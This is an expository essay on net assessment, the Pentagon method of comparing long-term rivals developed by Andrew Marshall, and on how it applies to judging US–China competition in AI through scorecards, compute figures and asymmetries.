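# Net assessment as a method, and its application to US–China competition in AI

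## What net assessment is and where it came from

Net assessment is a way of judging how two rivals stand relative to each other over the long run. US government officials developed it in the early 1970s to find out how the United States was faring in its military competition with the Soviet Union. Its main developer was Andrew Marshall, an economist by training who later directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA) for more than forty years. An analyst using the method studies how the rivals differ, how each responds to the other, and where present trends lead. The current competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI) raises similar questions about which country is ahead, in what respects, and for how long.

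### Definitions

Net assessment has no textbooks, and people learn it by apprenticeship. Most of the published definitions come from former staff of Marshall's office and their collaborators, so they describe the method as its practitioners see it. Thomas Skypek's *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (2010) starts from two of these definitions. Eliot Cohen, a political scientist who was a military assistant to the office's director in the 1980s, called net assessment "the appraisal of military balances". A balance here is how two sides compare, in quantity and quality, in a specified contest. Stephen Rosen, who worked in the office as a civilian, called it "the analysis of the interaction of national security establishments in peacetime and war".

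Cohen's definition specifies what is to be judged, while Rosen's emphasises interaction, the process by which one side's actions change what the other does, and counts peacetime as part of the contest. Peacetime matters because the Cold War rivals competed for decades through budgets and weapons programmes without fighting each other directly.

Skypek thinks both definitions are sound but thin, and defines net assessment more fully as a "comparative, diagnostic, and forward-looking" approach to national security, applied to long-term political and military competitions between states. It is comparative because the analyst examines one's own side and the rival together (Blue and Red in defence shorthand), hoping to find asymmetries, which are differences that give one side an advantage or a weakness. It is forward-looking because the analyst projects long-term trends into scenarios that test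 how the balance might work out over the next twenty to twenty-five years. Skypek follows Cohen in adding doctrine, meaning how each side intends to use its forces, to the list of things to study.

Some assessments cover a region, such as the balance between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe, while others cover a function, such as nuclear forces or naval power. An assessment of AI would be functional, although AI fits that category less neatly than military technologies such as submarines because it is also used throughout the civilian economy.

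The word "net" puzzles most newcomers. Paul Bracken (2006), in *Net Assessment*, compares it with a business's net profit, which is what remains after subtracting costs from revenue. A net assessment likewise considers what both Red and Blue are doing before reaching an overall judgement. The comparison explains the word well, but an assessor cannot simply subtract one side's column from the other's, because tanks, training and political will have no common unit as revenue and costs do.

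Bracken, a Yale professor who worked with the method's practitioners for many years, also explains why it took a special effort to put the two sides together. Large organisations divide big problems among departments. In the United States, the armed forces knew the American war plans, the civilian intelligence agencies knew a good deal about the Soviet Union, and each guarded its secrets. Many people assumed that someone was combining this knowledge.

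In the 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, were trying to estimate how hard the Soviet Union could strike with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had such unreliable engines that few could have crossed the Arctic and reached the United States, but only a very small number of intelligence officials knew this, and secrecy rules stopped them from telling RAND. The resulting studies badly overstated Soviet striking power, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing. By Bracken's account, the error distorted American views of how much risk the United States could safely take.

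### How it differs from other kinds of analysis

Net assessment compares both sides of a competition, while threat assessment studies only the rival's capabilities and intentions. People who have only heard of net assessment often confuse the two. A threat assessment of the Soviet bombers would cover their number, range, engines and planned use. A net assessor would want all of this and would also ask how the bombers would fare against American air defences, what those defences cost, and how Soviet commanders saw their own chances. Half of the work is therefore about one's own side, and Skypek insists that it be as dispassionate as the other half, which is difficult for officials who have programmes to protect.

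Net assessment differs from systems analysis in method. A systems analyst calculates the most efficient option, such as the mix of bombers and missiles that would destroy a list of targets at the lowest cost within a given budget. This works when someone has already stated the problem precisely. Most problems that net assessors face have not been stated precisely, so, Bracken writes, net assessors usually use scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgement, which require little structure at the outset.

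The quarrel was also about substance. Systems analysts tended to leave bureaucratic behaviour out of their models, and Bracken thinks this led them to misread the Soviet Union. Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous engineers got more than their share of defence money year after year, so the resulting weapons did not reflect a carefully optimised plan to exploit American weaknesses.

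This freedom makes the judgement in a net assessment much harder to check than a systems analyst's answer, which an outsider can recompute. Skypek allows the assessor considerable choice of both questions and methods, so two competent people can start from the same evidence and reach different conclusions about the balance.

The sources disagree about whether net assessment is strategic planning. Bracken states that it is not. *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls it "a form of strategic planning" peculiar to ONA. Much of the disagreement is about wording, since everyone agrees that the assessments exist to help senior officials make strategy. But Bracken's usage is better because it separates two jobs that different people do. A planner decides what to do and with what means, while a net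 assessor describes the competition. The assessor may say what any good strategy would have to take into account but rarely recommends a particular one, since that choice belongs to the policymaker.

The officials who first defined the method for the White House in 1973 wrote that its main job should be "diagnosis", by which they meant making new problems and opportunities in national security clear and putting them in order. This emphasis on diagnosis comes partly from the division of labour just described and partly from a view about where large organisations go wrong. Bracken argues that their worst errors seldom come from bad estimates, and more often come from nobody having made an estimate at all.

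In one of his stories, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn told a Pentagon audience in the 1970s that he and his colleagues at the Hudson Institute were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn said he had put two junior people on the subject for a couple of days the week before, which was more thought than the whole Department of Defense had given it. If neglect is the usual failure, then finding the important question is more useful than refining the answer to a familiar one. An analyst who is promoting a solution will also find it hard to stay even-handed about the problem.

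### The founding documents, 1971–1973

Net assessment came to the White House through intelligence reform. On 5 November 1971 President Richard Nixon issued a memorandum on organising and managing the foreign intelligence community, and his staff later justified a programme of net assessments as a way to carry it out. Marshall joined the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's coordinating body for foreign and defence policy, and ran a Net Assessment Group there, but for a long time he made no progress.

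He described the delays in a memorandum of 7 March 1973 to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, now in the file for Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973). In August 1972 the group had proposed a study comparing the efficiency and effectiveness of the American and Soviet military establishments. Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, opposed it because he did not want an interdepartmental group to do the work, and he objected that nobody yet had a well-understood method. In October Kissinger approved a more cautious approach but preferred to wait until after the presidential election. In late November the group timed a new draft for a committee meeting that never took place.

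By March, Marshall was presenting Kissinger with five options, the last of which was to abandon the effort. He favoured a quiet agreement with Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor, to begin with one modest study. Another option was to have several departments jointly work out what net assessment was. Such a group, Marshall wrote, was "not likely to produce much of value", and the exercise made sense only as a ploy to draw in the major players. But no one, including the Pentagon, could plausibly object to it.

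Three weeks later, on 29 March, Kissinger ordered that kind of study. His *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973), or NSSM 178, directed the State Department, the Defense Department and the Director of Central Intelligence to form an ad hoc group under Marshall, the head of the NSC's Net Assessment Group. The group had until 15 May to define the process, list suitable topics, discuss methods and settle who would report to whom. The exercise proved more useful than Marshall had expected, because the group's paper is the source of the description of net assessment as diagnosis.

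Nixon accepted the group's recommendations that summer. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, Kissinger set up a standing committee with members from State, Defense and intelligence and a chairman from the NSC staff. Requests for assessments would go out as study memoranda, and an NSC committee on intelligence would review the results. All the senior officials Marshall consulted on the plan agreed to it except Admiral Thomas Moorer, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

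Kissinger made the first request on 1 September 1973, in *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973), or NSSM 186. He called for a national net assessment of what it cost the United States and the Soviet Union to produce, maintain and operate comparable military forces. The subject was close to the one Laird had blocked a year earlier. The Department of Defense was to do the work in consultation with Marshall's group, beginning with ground forces. Kissinger wanted a first report on those forces by 1 November.

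Kissinger's request shows what net assessment was meant to cover. He asked for costs and for the performance of comparable units, which any systems analyst could have supplied. He also asked about the state of the competition, its trends, the areas where the United States had a comparative advantage or disadvantage, and the problems and opportunities that followed, but he did not ask what the country should buy.

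Marshall explained his approach in a memorandum called "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments", whose date is uncertain. Skypek cites an archive copy dated 10 April 1973, twelve days after NSSM 178, which would have been a natural time for Marshall to set out his ideas as chairman of the new group. Other writers date the memorandum to August 1972, when his staff was drafting its first proposal. He may well have used the same text twice. On either date, he wrote it at the NSC, before he had an office in the Pentagon.

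Writers also disagree about when that office began. Skypek dates it to a Defense Department directive of 6 December 1971, entitled "Director of Net Assessment". The department's own historians, in the Office of the Secretary of War's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026), date the director's post to 1973, and CNAS traces the office to an agreement that year between Kissinger and James Schlesinger, by then Secretary of Defense. The two dates are compatible. In his complaint of March 1973, Marshall refers to several net assessment efforts already under way in the Pentagon and remarks that the one serving Laird directly "never really produced anything". The Pentagon had a directive and some activity from 1971, but the office people call ONA started when Marshall arrived in the autumn of 1973.

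### The office and its director

Marshall took a master's degree in economics at the University of Chicago in 1949 and then spent more than two decades at RAND. He worked there on the nuclear balance and, in 1972, set out a framework for long-term competition with the Soviet Union. Skypek dates his appointment as director to 18 October 1973, while the official list gives 16 November as the start of his tenure. The dates may differ because the list sometimes uses the date of appointment and sometimes the date of swearing-in. Marshall served under every president from Nixon to Barack Obama and left on 5 January 2015. James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, succeeded him that May.

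The office was tiny by Pentagon standards. In 2025, CNAS put its size at about a dozen staff and its research budget at roughly $20 million. Spending varied considerably from year to year. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2016 Budget Estimates* lists about $9.7 million for the office in fiscal year 2014, $28.7 million in 2015 and $9.1 million in 2016. These figures come from a single operations account and may not include all of the office's spending. Much of the money went to think tanks and other outside researchers.

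The office was small, but its director was a principal staff assistant to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense. The staff sent their findings straight to the department's leaders so that no one in between could block or weaken them. Marshall summarized the arrangement as "We're here to inform, not to please".

Cohen recalled, in a passage quoted by The New York Times (2025), that many of the office's products were highly classified. Some became well known, such as Marshall's assessment of the military standoff in Central Europe, but others went to only one or two readers. This secrecy protected candour but left outsiders with little means of judging the quality of the work, and the office's record remains in dispute.

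On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, closed the Office of Net Assessment. His memorandum, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*, moved the civilian staff to other posts in the department, returned the military staff to their services and cancelled the office's research contracts. A month earlier Senator Chuck Grassley had written to Hegseth, asking whether the office was still necessary and accusing it of waste. Hegseth also gave his deputy thirty days to produce a plan for rebuilding the office in line with the secretary's priorities.

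The rebuilding took longer than might be expected from the deadline. Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, in downgraded form and with a smaller budget. Its standing at the end of 2026 is unclear from the public record. The Office of the Secretary of War (a name the department has been allowed to use for the secretary's office since September 2025) updated its list of key officials in August 2026. The list still places the director's post among former and disestablished positions, gives 13 March 2025 as its last day, and names nobody after Baker. That section also includes posts that have lost rank, so the entry does not contradict the restoration. Most likely, a smaller office exists and its head no longer has the rank Marshall held.

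### Terms from AI

A few terms from AI will recur. Compute is the computing power available to train and run AI models, and it depends on a supply of advanced chips. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and it may be well behind the frontier a year later. An open-weight model is one whose developers publish its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, including people in a rival country. Diffusion is the spread of AI into use across an economy, a government and an army. A country may build excellent models and still be slow at diffusion, or it may quickly put other people's models to work. Export controls are legal limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related technology abroad, which the United States uses to restrict China's access to compute.

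## Counting and judging: from force comparisons to AI scorecards

The simplest way to compare two rival countries is to count what each one has. Cold War analysts counted divisions, tanks and warships. People who compare the United States and China in AI count models, papers, patents, chips and dollars, and some combine the counts into one score per country. Marshall argued, before and after he joined the Pentagon, that military counts do not measure the balance between two rivals. Most of his reasons also apply to AI scorecards.

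### Marshall on military power

In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) argued that military power exists only in relation to a particular opponent. He thought it unclear what people meant by the common claim that American forces were more powerful in 1966 than in 1960, because other countries had strengthened their forces too. A useful measure would describe how well one country's forces could deal with another's in a range of specific situations.

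Most published estimates of military power counted forces without judging how a war would go. Marshall's example was the yearly survey by the Institute for Strategic Studies, which listed each country's population, length of military service, defence budget and number of major units. He called these surveys very useful, but thought that tabulating forces evaded the problem by leaving that judgment to readers. Readers who see similar figures for two countries tend to assume that equal forces mean equal power. Geography alone can make that false, because an army far from its bases may be unable to use the forces it has.

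He knew of one attempt to take distance seriously, which compared the United States with China. Analysts drew lines on a map of Asia to show how far away each country could keep a given number of units supplied over the existing transport routes. The American and Chinese lines met well inside the continent, even in difficult areas such as the northern borders of India. This result, which a table of troop numbers could not have shown, contradicted the common assumption that China would have the advantage close to its own borders.

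Marshall used a single counterexample, the German defeat of the French and British armies in 1940, to reject the claim that equal forces produce a stalemate. Skypek points out that the Allies had more forces overall, and that the Germans overcame this by using theirs in new ways. But he adds that the Germans outnumbered the Allies in the sector of the main German breakthrough. A count of forces in that sector would have given some warning, while the overall total was misleading. States with larger forces have also won most of their wars against states with smaller ones. So numbers matter, but an analyst has to know which ones to look at and how commanders are likely to use their forces.

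The calculations available in 1966 were little help in assessing commanders, because they usually assumed that both sides would handle their forces equally well. Marshall wanted estimates that allowed for the usual amount of "human error, misguided doctrine, and stodgy planning". He also doubted forecasts based on a rival's present forces, which become less useful as the analyst looks five, ten or fifteen years ahead. Beyond about four or five years, a good forecast requires understanding how military organisations make decisions. In a RAND planning game, players designed forces for each side under realistic budgets, but they scrapped ineffective weapons quickly and followed a single policy, which real military bureaucracies seldom do.

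Comparing like with like also affected what governments did. Marshall described a "symmetry syndrome" in military planning. When an opponent bought bombers, planners tended to buy more bombers instead of more air defences. At a conference on surprise attack in 1958, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviet delegates wanted to monitor ground forces in Central Europe. Each side tried to persuade the other that it was worried about the wrong thing. Nobody proposed a trade in which Soviet inspectors watched Western ground forces and Western inspectors watched Soviet missiles, and Marshall blamed the assumption that a fair arrangement must be symmetrical. He suspected that symmetry also appealed to planners because it spared them the difficult work of estimating how a war would turn out.

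### Counting warships

A few months after Marshall became director of net assessment, he reviewed the US Navy's net assessment of the American and Soviet fleets. The review mattered because Schlesinger thought about American defence in terms of three main balances: nuclear forces, Central Europe and naval power. In *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment*, Marshall (1974) told Rear Admiral Harry Train that he agreed with the general conclusions but found the measures "still rather crude". He warned that anyone with a moderate knowledge of the subject could partly discredit them.

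The Navy's charts of offensive strength matched American aircraft carriers one for one with Soviet missile ships, or with bombers that carried anti-ship missiles. They left out submarines armed with torpedoes. They also showed a dramatic improvement in the American position as soon as the Navy deployed Harpoon, a new anti-ship missile. Marshall asked why the Navy had not done this before if it was that easy, and whether the Soviets were "going to stand still and let this happen to them".

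He proposed instead plotting how many tons of explosives each fleet could deliver at each distance from its ships and aircraft. The curves for missiles would drop sharply at the limit of their range, while those for carrier aircraft would slope more gently, since an aircraft can trade payload for distance. This would describe what the fleets could do rather than how many ships they had, though analysts would still need to estimate the chance of hitting anything. He thought a simple count of anti-submarine forces greatly understated the American advantage in quality, and suggested weighting each ship or aircraft by its probability of destroying a submarine in some standard situation.

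Even a better measure would not have settled which war the Navy was preparing for. Its analysts had studied a war fought only at sea, in which heavy losses to Soviet submarines suggested that the United States should buy more anti-submarine forces. By 1974 people thought other wars were more plausible, such as a short one in Europe or a limited one in the Persian Gulf. Marshall wrote that the extra anti-submarine forces would not help much in those wars, and that the Navy would need more numerous and flexible offensive forces. A ship's value therefore depends on the scenario, and an analyst who counts ships has to assume one, even without mentioning it.

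He also doubted that parity with the Soviet fleet would be enough. The United States had to defend sea routes and support its commitments overseas, while the Soviet navy had the easier task of disrupting those efforts. An American fleet equal to the Soviet one could therefore still be unable to do its job.

Marshall still used counts himself. The Navy's assessment ended with a claim that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States in ships, and he cast doubt on this expert judgement with a simple comparison of tonnage. Between 1968 and 1972, a tough period for the US Navy, the United States produced 1,513,000 tons of warships and auxiliaries, while the Soviet Union produced 511,000.

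### The dispute over Central Europe

In the 1980s scholars publicly debated how to compare the NATO and Warsaw Pact armies in Central Europe. In 1982 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that the Soviet Union could not win quickly there. By his figures the Pact had 2.8 times as much artillery as NATO, 2.5 times as many tanks and 1.2 times as many standing troops. He thought this advantage was too small, partly because of a rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength where it hopes to break through.

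The rule concerns local strength, and an overall ratio is a poor measure of that. Suppose a defender spreads 100 units evenly over ten sectors and faces an attacker with 200. The overall ratio is only 2:1, but the attacker can use 80 units to match the defender in eight sectors and send the other 120 against the remaining two, where the ratio is then 6:1. The defender has to notice the concentration and move reserves in time. An estimate of the balance therefore depends on warning, mobilisation, terrain and the speed of command. Mearsheimer went well beyond counting tanks and discussed all of these factors.

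Mearsheimer's critics still thought he relied too heavily on the 3:1 rule. Joshua Epstein, who had a rival model of the same war, attacked the rule using Trevor Dupuy's historical battle data, and Mearsheimer in turn attacked the data. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) traces the dispute to the summer of 1989, when the editors of *International Security* published Dupuy's rebuttal and ended the exchange.

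Cohen's objection was broader. His article "Toward Better Net Assessment", published in the same journal in the summer of 1988, criticised how Mearsheimer, Barry Posen and others had assessed the balance. Skypek cites it as a warning against relying too much on the size and deployment of forces, and for the view that an assessment is incomplete if it separates military decisions from political ones. This mattered in Central Europe because NATO's governments would have had to agree to mobilise. Cohen thought the Pact might be able to prepare an attack quietly enough that they would agree too late.

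Posen (1988), in *Is NATO Decisively Outnumbered?*, concluded that NATO and Warsaw Pact ground forces were roughly equal after crediting NATO for its greater relative efforts in command and logistics and making what he considered reasonable assumptions about mobilisation. Both adjustments required judgements that a count of divisions could not supply. Thomson (1988), in *An Unfavorable Situation*, assessed the same balance and found it unfavourable to NATO. He criticised people who said only that they thought the balance was better than others did, calling such statements "analytically without content".

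A defence study group that Congress had created asked for a net assessment of the Central European balance covering quality, readiness, mobilisation and the ability to keep fighting. In December 1988, RAND published a revised version that better described how the competing approaches differed.

Mearsheimer and Posen replied to Cohen in the spring of 1989, in an exchange of letters called "Reassessing Net Assessment", and Mearsheimer defended the 3:1 rule at length in the same issue. There is a good case for their method. Posen had argued in *Measuring the European Conventional Balance* (1984) that NATO could not spend its scarce resources wisely without first assessing the balance carefully. An analyst who writes down the assumptions behind such an assessment lets a critic change one and see how the result changes. In *The Case for Campaign Analysis*, Tecott and Halterman (2021) later described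 this kind of study as six steps: choosing a question, developing a scenario, building a model, assigning values, testing how sensitive the result is to those values, and presenting it. They defended Mearsheimer against the complaint that he had left out air power, because he believed it favoured NATO and including it would therefore have strengthened his conclusion. But they warned against drawing too much from a single scenario.

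The criticism continued long after the Cold War. An article in Military Strategy Magazine used the British corps in Germany as its main example of the flaws in Mearsheimer's analysis, and insisted that theory should come from the real experience of war. No war in Central Europe ever tested any of these estimates. Cohen was right that the important disagreements concerned politics, warning and behaviour, which force ratios do not settle, but Mearsheimer and Posen made those disagreements easier to find by publishing their assumptions.

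### How an AI scorecard works

The builder of an AI scorecard usually goes through four steps: choosing indicators, converting them to a common scale, giving each a weight and adding them up. The result is a weighted sum,

S = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is a country's score on indicator i, wᵢ is the weight of that indicator, and the weights add up to 1.

The second step is necessary because indicators in different units, such as patents and dollars, can't be added together. A common solution is to pick a low value L and a high value U for each indicator and convert a raw value v into 100 × (v − L)/(U − L). A country at L then scores 0 and a country at U scores 100. If the builder takes L and U from the countries in the sample, a comparison of two countries always gives one of them 100 and the other 0, however close they are. Fixed values avoid this problem, but the builder then has to decide what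 they should be.

The choice of weights can decide which country comes first. Suppose that country A scores 90 for research and 50 for adoption, while country B scores 60 and 80. With weights of 0.6 for research and 0.4 for adoption, A leads 74 to 68. With the weights reversed, B leads 72 to 66. With equal weights, they tie at 70. The countries' scores are the same in all three cases, so the ranking depends on the opinion of the scorecard's builder about how much research matters compared with adoption.

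Marshall had met the same difficulty in studies that compared possible military forces across several kinds of war. A force might do well in one war and badly in another, so to pick the best overall, an analyst had to weight the wars by subjective judgments of their likelihood and importance. No weighting is needed if one force is best in every war. Designers of new forces could often achieve this, but Marshall thought that one existing force would rarely be better than another in every war.

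A recent index of the United States and China comes fairly close. In *Quantifying the AI Gap*, Li and Yin (2025) gave the United States 68.1 and China 59.4 across seven dimensions, using fixed high and low values. They chose the weights by combining expert judgement with data. The table shows the points each dimension contributed to the total and its score out of 100, which is those points divided by the weight.

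| Dimension | Weight | US points | China points | US score | China score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20% | 11.3 | 10.3 | 57 | 52 |
| Industry and economy | 20% | 14.8 | 11.2 | 74 | 56 |
| Technical performance | 15% | 12.9 | 9.98 | 86 | 67 |
| Education and talent | 15% | 9.03 | 8.72 | 60 | 58 |
| AI for science | 10% | 7.15 | 6.91 | 72 | 69 |
| Policy and governance | 10% | 8.9 | 5.3 | 89 | 53 |
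| Social impact | 10% | 4.1 | 7.0 | 41 | 70 |

The United States leads on six of the seven dimensions, so its first place is hard to overturn by changing the weights. If all seven counted equally, the gap would shrink only from 8.7 points to about 7.7. China would draw level if the weight on social impact rose from 10 per cent of the total to about 31 per cent, with the other weights reduced in proportion.

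The size of the lead is less certain. The policy and governance dimension contributes 3.6 points to it, as much as industry and economy, which has twice the weight. Li and Yin justify the high American score partly by the rapid growth in federal and state action on AI legislation. But a new law may help a country's AI developers, slow them down or do neither, so having more laws does not obviously put a country ahead. Without this dimension, the lead falls to about 5.7 points.

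Scores also depend on the category to which each measure is assigned. Li and Yin list robot installations among their industry data, but they cite China's 51.1 per cent share of new industrial robots in 2023 to explain its lead in social impact. Factory robots seem to belong under industry, which has twice the weight of social impact.

Many of the underlying figures come from the AI Index, an annual Stanford University report on research, the economy, policy and other subjects. According to the 2025 edition, as Li and Yin cite it, American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024 and Chinese institutions 15, and private investment in AI was nearly twelve times as high in the United States as in China. In the composite index, the American score for industry and economy is only about 1.3 times the Chinese one. Scaling investment and combining it with other indicators hid most of the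 difference, so readers who want to know about investment are better off with the original figure.

### One indicator, several meanings

Single indicators avoid the problem of weights, but they can be just as misleading. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) cites an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government research institute, that China has about 39 per cent of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity and the United States 31 per cent. But it also reports that the United States has 5,381 data centres and China about 449, which puts the United States ahead by twelve to one on another measure of computing infrastructure.

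Both figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. A count of data centres gives a small company's server room the same weight as a vast AI facility, and it includes sites that do no AI work. A share of intelligent computing capacity excludes the ordinary sites and accounts for size, but it depends on which chips qualify as AI chips, how the analyst rates the speed of old and new ones, and whether idle chips count. It also depends on whether the analyst assigns capacity to the country where the machines stand or to the country whose companies control them.

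Even a perfect total would not show how a country's chips are distributed. Training a frontier model requires many advanced chips working closely together. The same capacity spread over hundreds of small sites is much less useful for training, though it may serve well for running finished models in businesses and government offices. Qian and Liu mention that China has difficulty making advanced chips and could schedule its existing capacity better. So China could have the larger total while the United States was better placed to train the most capable models. Anyone who quotes the 39 per cent should say whether it is meant to measure the ability to train frontier models or to run finished ones.

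Counts of models have a similar weakness. Qian and Liu report 109 representative foundation models (large general-purpose ones) from the United States in 2023 and 20 from China. These figures are not comparable with the 40 American and 15 Chinese notable models of 2024, because the two lists use different definitions. Switching from one list to the other would make American output appear to fall by more than 60 per cent in a year.

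Test results can also mislead because a test has a maximum score. Once the best models from both countries are close to it, the test can no longer show which is better. Qian and Liu report that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, shrank from 17.5 percentage points in 2023 to 0.3 by early 2024. Some of this was real progress by Chinese developers, but a gap can also shrink because scores are nearing the maximum.

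Figures also change their meaning as researchers reuse them. Qian and Liu write that 83 per cent of Chinese enterprises regularly use generative AI, and later cite a 2023 newspaper report that puts adoption at 15 per cent. The two numbers probably reflect different surveys and dates. For their economic model, they take the lower figure and assume that AI agents use 15 per cent of China's capital. The share of firms that have adopted a technology is a poor guide to the share of capital devoted to it, because a firm may use a chatbot every day and still have nearly all its capital in buildings and machinery.

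### The case for scorecards, and the limits of a sum

Scorecards have advantages over the kind of judgement that Marshall's office produced. The most important is openness, because anyone can check the arithmetic. For instance, Li and Yin also score seven regions of China, and give the eastern region around Shanghai a composite of 40.0. Applying their weights to the region's seven scores produces the same number. They do not mention that in four of the seven dimensions, the regions' scores add up to almost exactly 100. This strongly suggests that these scores are shares of a Chinese total, not scores against an outside benchmark. If so, the 40.0 for eastern China is not comparable with the 59.4 for the whole country or the 68.1 for the United States.

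Scorecards are also easy to build and repeat. Two researchers can build one from public data, and others can apply the same rules a year later, which makes scorecards useful for tracking change. An index that always overstates China's computing capacity by a fifth will still show how fast that capacity is growing, as long as the definitions and scale stay fixed. Li and Yin chose fixed high and low values for this reason, although they acknowledge that their index does not fully capture the surge in foundation models in 2024.

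The main weaknesses come from adding the scores. In a weighted sum, strength in one area can always make up for weakness in another, at a fixed rate. In Li and Yin's index, two extra points for policy and governance are worth one for research and development, however good or bad a country is at research. Real abilities often depend on each other. Suppose one country scores 100 for chips and 0 for engineers, while another scores 50 for both. With equal weights each gets 50, though the country without engineers cannot build anything. An index builder can fix this by multiplying the two scores and taking the square root, which gives the first country 0 and the second 50.

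Multiplication does not capture how rivals affect each other. The builder calculates the American score from American data and the Chinese score from Chinese data, and neither calculation includes a term for one side's response to the other. The formula therefore leaves out Marshall's question about whether the Soviets would stand still. If the United States tightens its export controls, a later edition may record a fall in Chinese compute or a rise in Chinese chip production, but it cannot show that the controls caused the change.

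A single score also ranks countries that may have no consistent order. If country A scores higher than B, and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Marshall pointed out that military power may not work this way. A may have the submarines to defeat B's fleet, and B the fleet to blockade C, while C has the anti-submarine aircraft to defeat A. No set of weights can produce three scores that match these results, because each country's strength depends on its opponent.

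Scores also need to be judged against what each country is trying to do. Staying ahead in frontier models is harder than following a few months behind and putting the results to use, much as the American navy had a harder task than the Soviet one, so equal scores would not mean that both countries were succeeding.

A total also hides differences that favor opposite sides. In Li and Yin's index, the American lead in policy and governance adds 3.6 points to the gap and the Chinese lead in social impact subtracts 2.9, so their combined effect is less than one point. Before weighting, these are the two largest differences in the index, at 36 and 29 points. A net assessor would begin with them and ask what they allow each country to do that the other cannot.

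## Asymmetries: how the two sides differ

Two countries differ in many ways, but only some of those differences are asymmetries, meaning they help or hurt one side in the competition. To find them, a net assessor lists the differences, asks which ones affect a stated objective, and then asks who can exploit them and for how long.

### From a difference to an advantage

Bracken explains the idea with the American car industry. In the 1970s General Motors saw Ford and Chrysler as its competitors. The three companies used the same technology, hired from the same labour markets and bought the same kind of steel, so they understood each other well. All three overlooked Toyota and Nissan, which had different histories and a fundamentally different approach to inventory and production. In Bracken's view, this is why General Motors and Ford lost market share to Japanese companies for the next thirty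 years.

Rivals that resemble each other are the easiest to compare, because the same figures exist for all of them. An analyst in Detroit could have tabulated wages, steel prices and factory output for the three American carmakers without asking how Toyota managed its stock of parts. American AI companies may likewise compare themselves mainly with each other. Colin Kahl, a Stanford professor who was the Pentagon's policy chief under Joe Biden, told Christopher Chivvis in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that Silicon Valley was obsessed with winning the AI race. People there mostly meant the race between OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few others, which compete for the same researchers and mainly sell access to closed models.

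In 1975 Toyota also differed from General Motors in its language, its location and the size of its cars, and an observer could not easily have known which differences would matter. Stating an objective shortens the list of differences to consider. Private capital matters a great deal if the aim is to train the most capable model next year, but less if the aim is to get factory managers to use existing models, which depends more on their habits, their staff and the machines they already own.

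The last step is to ask whether an advantage will last long enough to be used. If Blue needs three years to use an advantage and Red needs two to catch up, the advantage is worth little. The United States and its allies have a long time to use their advantage in the machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate by the bank's analysts that no Chinese lithography company will threaten ASML for at least a decade. China's lead in open-weight models is less secure, because American companies could publish their own best models within weeks.

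The assessor also has to ask who holds each advantage. ASML is Dutch, and Taiwan leads in making advanced chips, Japan in many of the chemicals and wafers, and South Korea in memory. Washington can use the lead in chip supply only as long as these governments cooperate.

The two sides can differ in what they pay attention to. Bracken's example in 2006 was nuclear weapons, which Americans had come to regard as relics of the Cold War while China, India and others were renewing their programmes. A count of warheads would have shown a large American lead but not this difference.

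### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that a rival thinks and chooses as one does. It leads analysts to overlook asymmetries. Bracken thinks Americans very commonly assume that their competitors are more or less like the United States.

Analysts use market data and American utilities' published plans for meeting future demand, which usually cover twenty years, to estimate how much electricity AI data centres will get. In the RAND working paper *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) warn that this approach would mislead an analyst studying China, where the state can build against market signals. Beijing ordered long transmission lines from the western provinces to the coast, made state-owned companies pay for them and compelled the eastern provinces to take the electricity. An analyst who considered only profitability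 would have expected China to build far fewer lines.

Assuming that Beijing can build whatever it decides to build would be as serious a mistake as assuming that it follows prices. Kalra and colleagues chose well-documented projects tied to national strategy, and they acknowledge that these may not be representative. One of their cases is Neom, the Saudi government's planned city in the desert, where the state has kept spending but has had to scale back several parts because of cost overruns.

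Analysts can guard against misreading a rival by looking for the reasons for its choices in its own circumstances. To an American company, publishing a model's weights looks like giving away revenue. A Chinese company that lacks the chips to serve millions of customers gives up less, because people who download its model run it on their own machines.

### What each country has

The United States' largest advantage is in compute, although its size depends on whether one counts computing power or chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a research group's collection of estimates, puts 72 per cent of the AI compute acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, a figure that includes Chinese-made chips. A Taiwanese news report on the same research, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips. The average AI chip in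 China therefore has little more than half the computing power of the average AI chip worldwide.

China's share is smaller when computing is counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that all Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The share is larger if every kind of computing is included. Wu Hequan, of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, puts it at 21 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for the United States, according to Li (2026), *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, in the state-run Global Times. This is still well below the 39 per cent that a Chinese government institute estimated for "intelligent computing".

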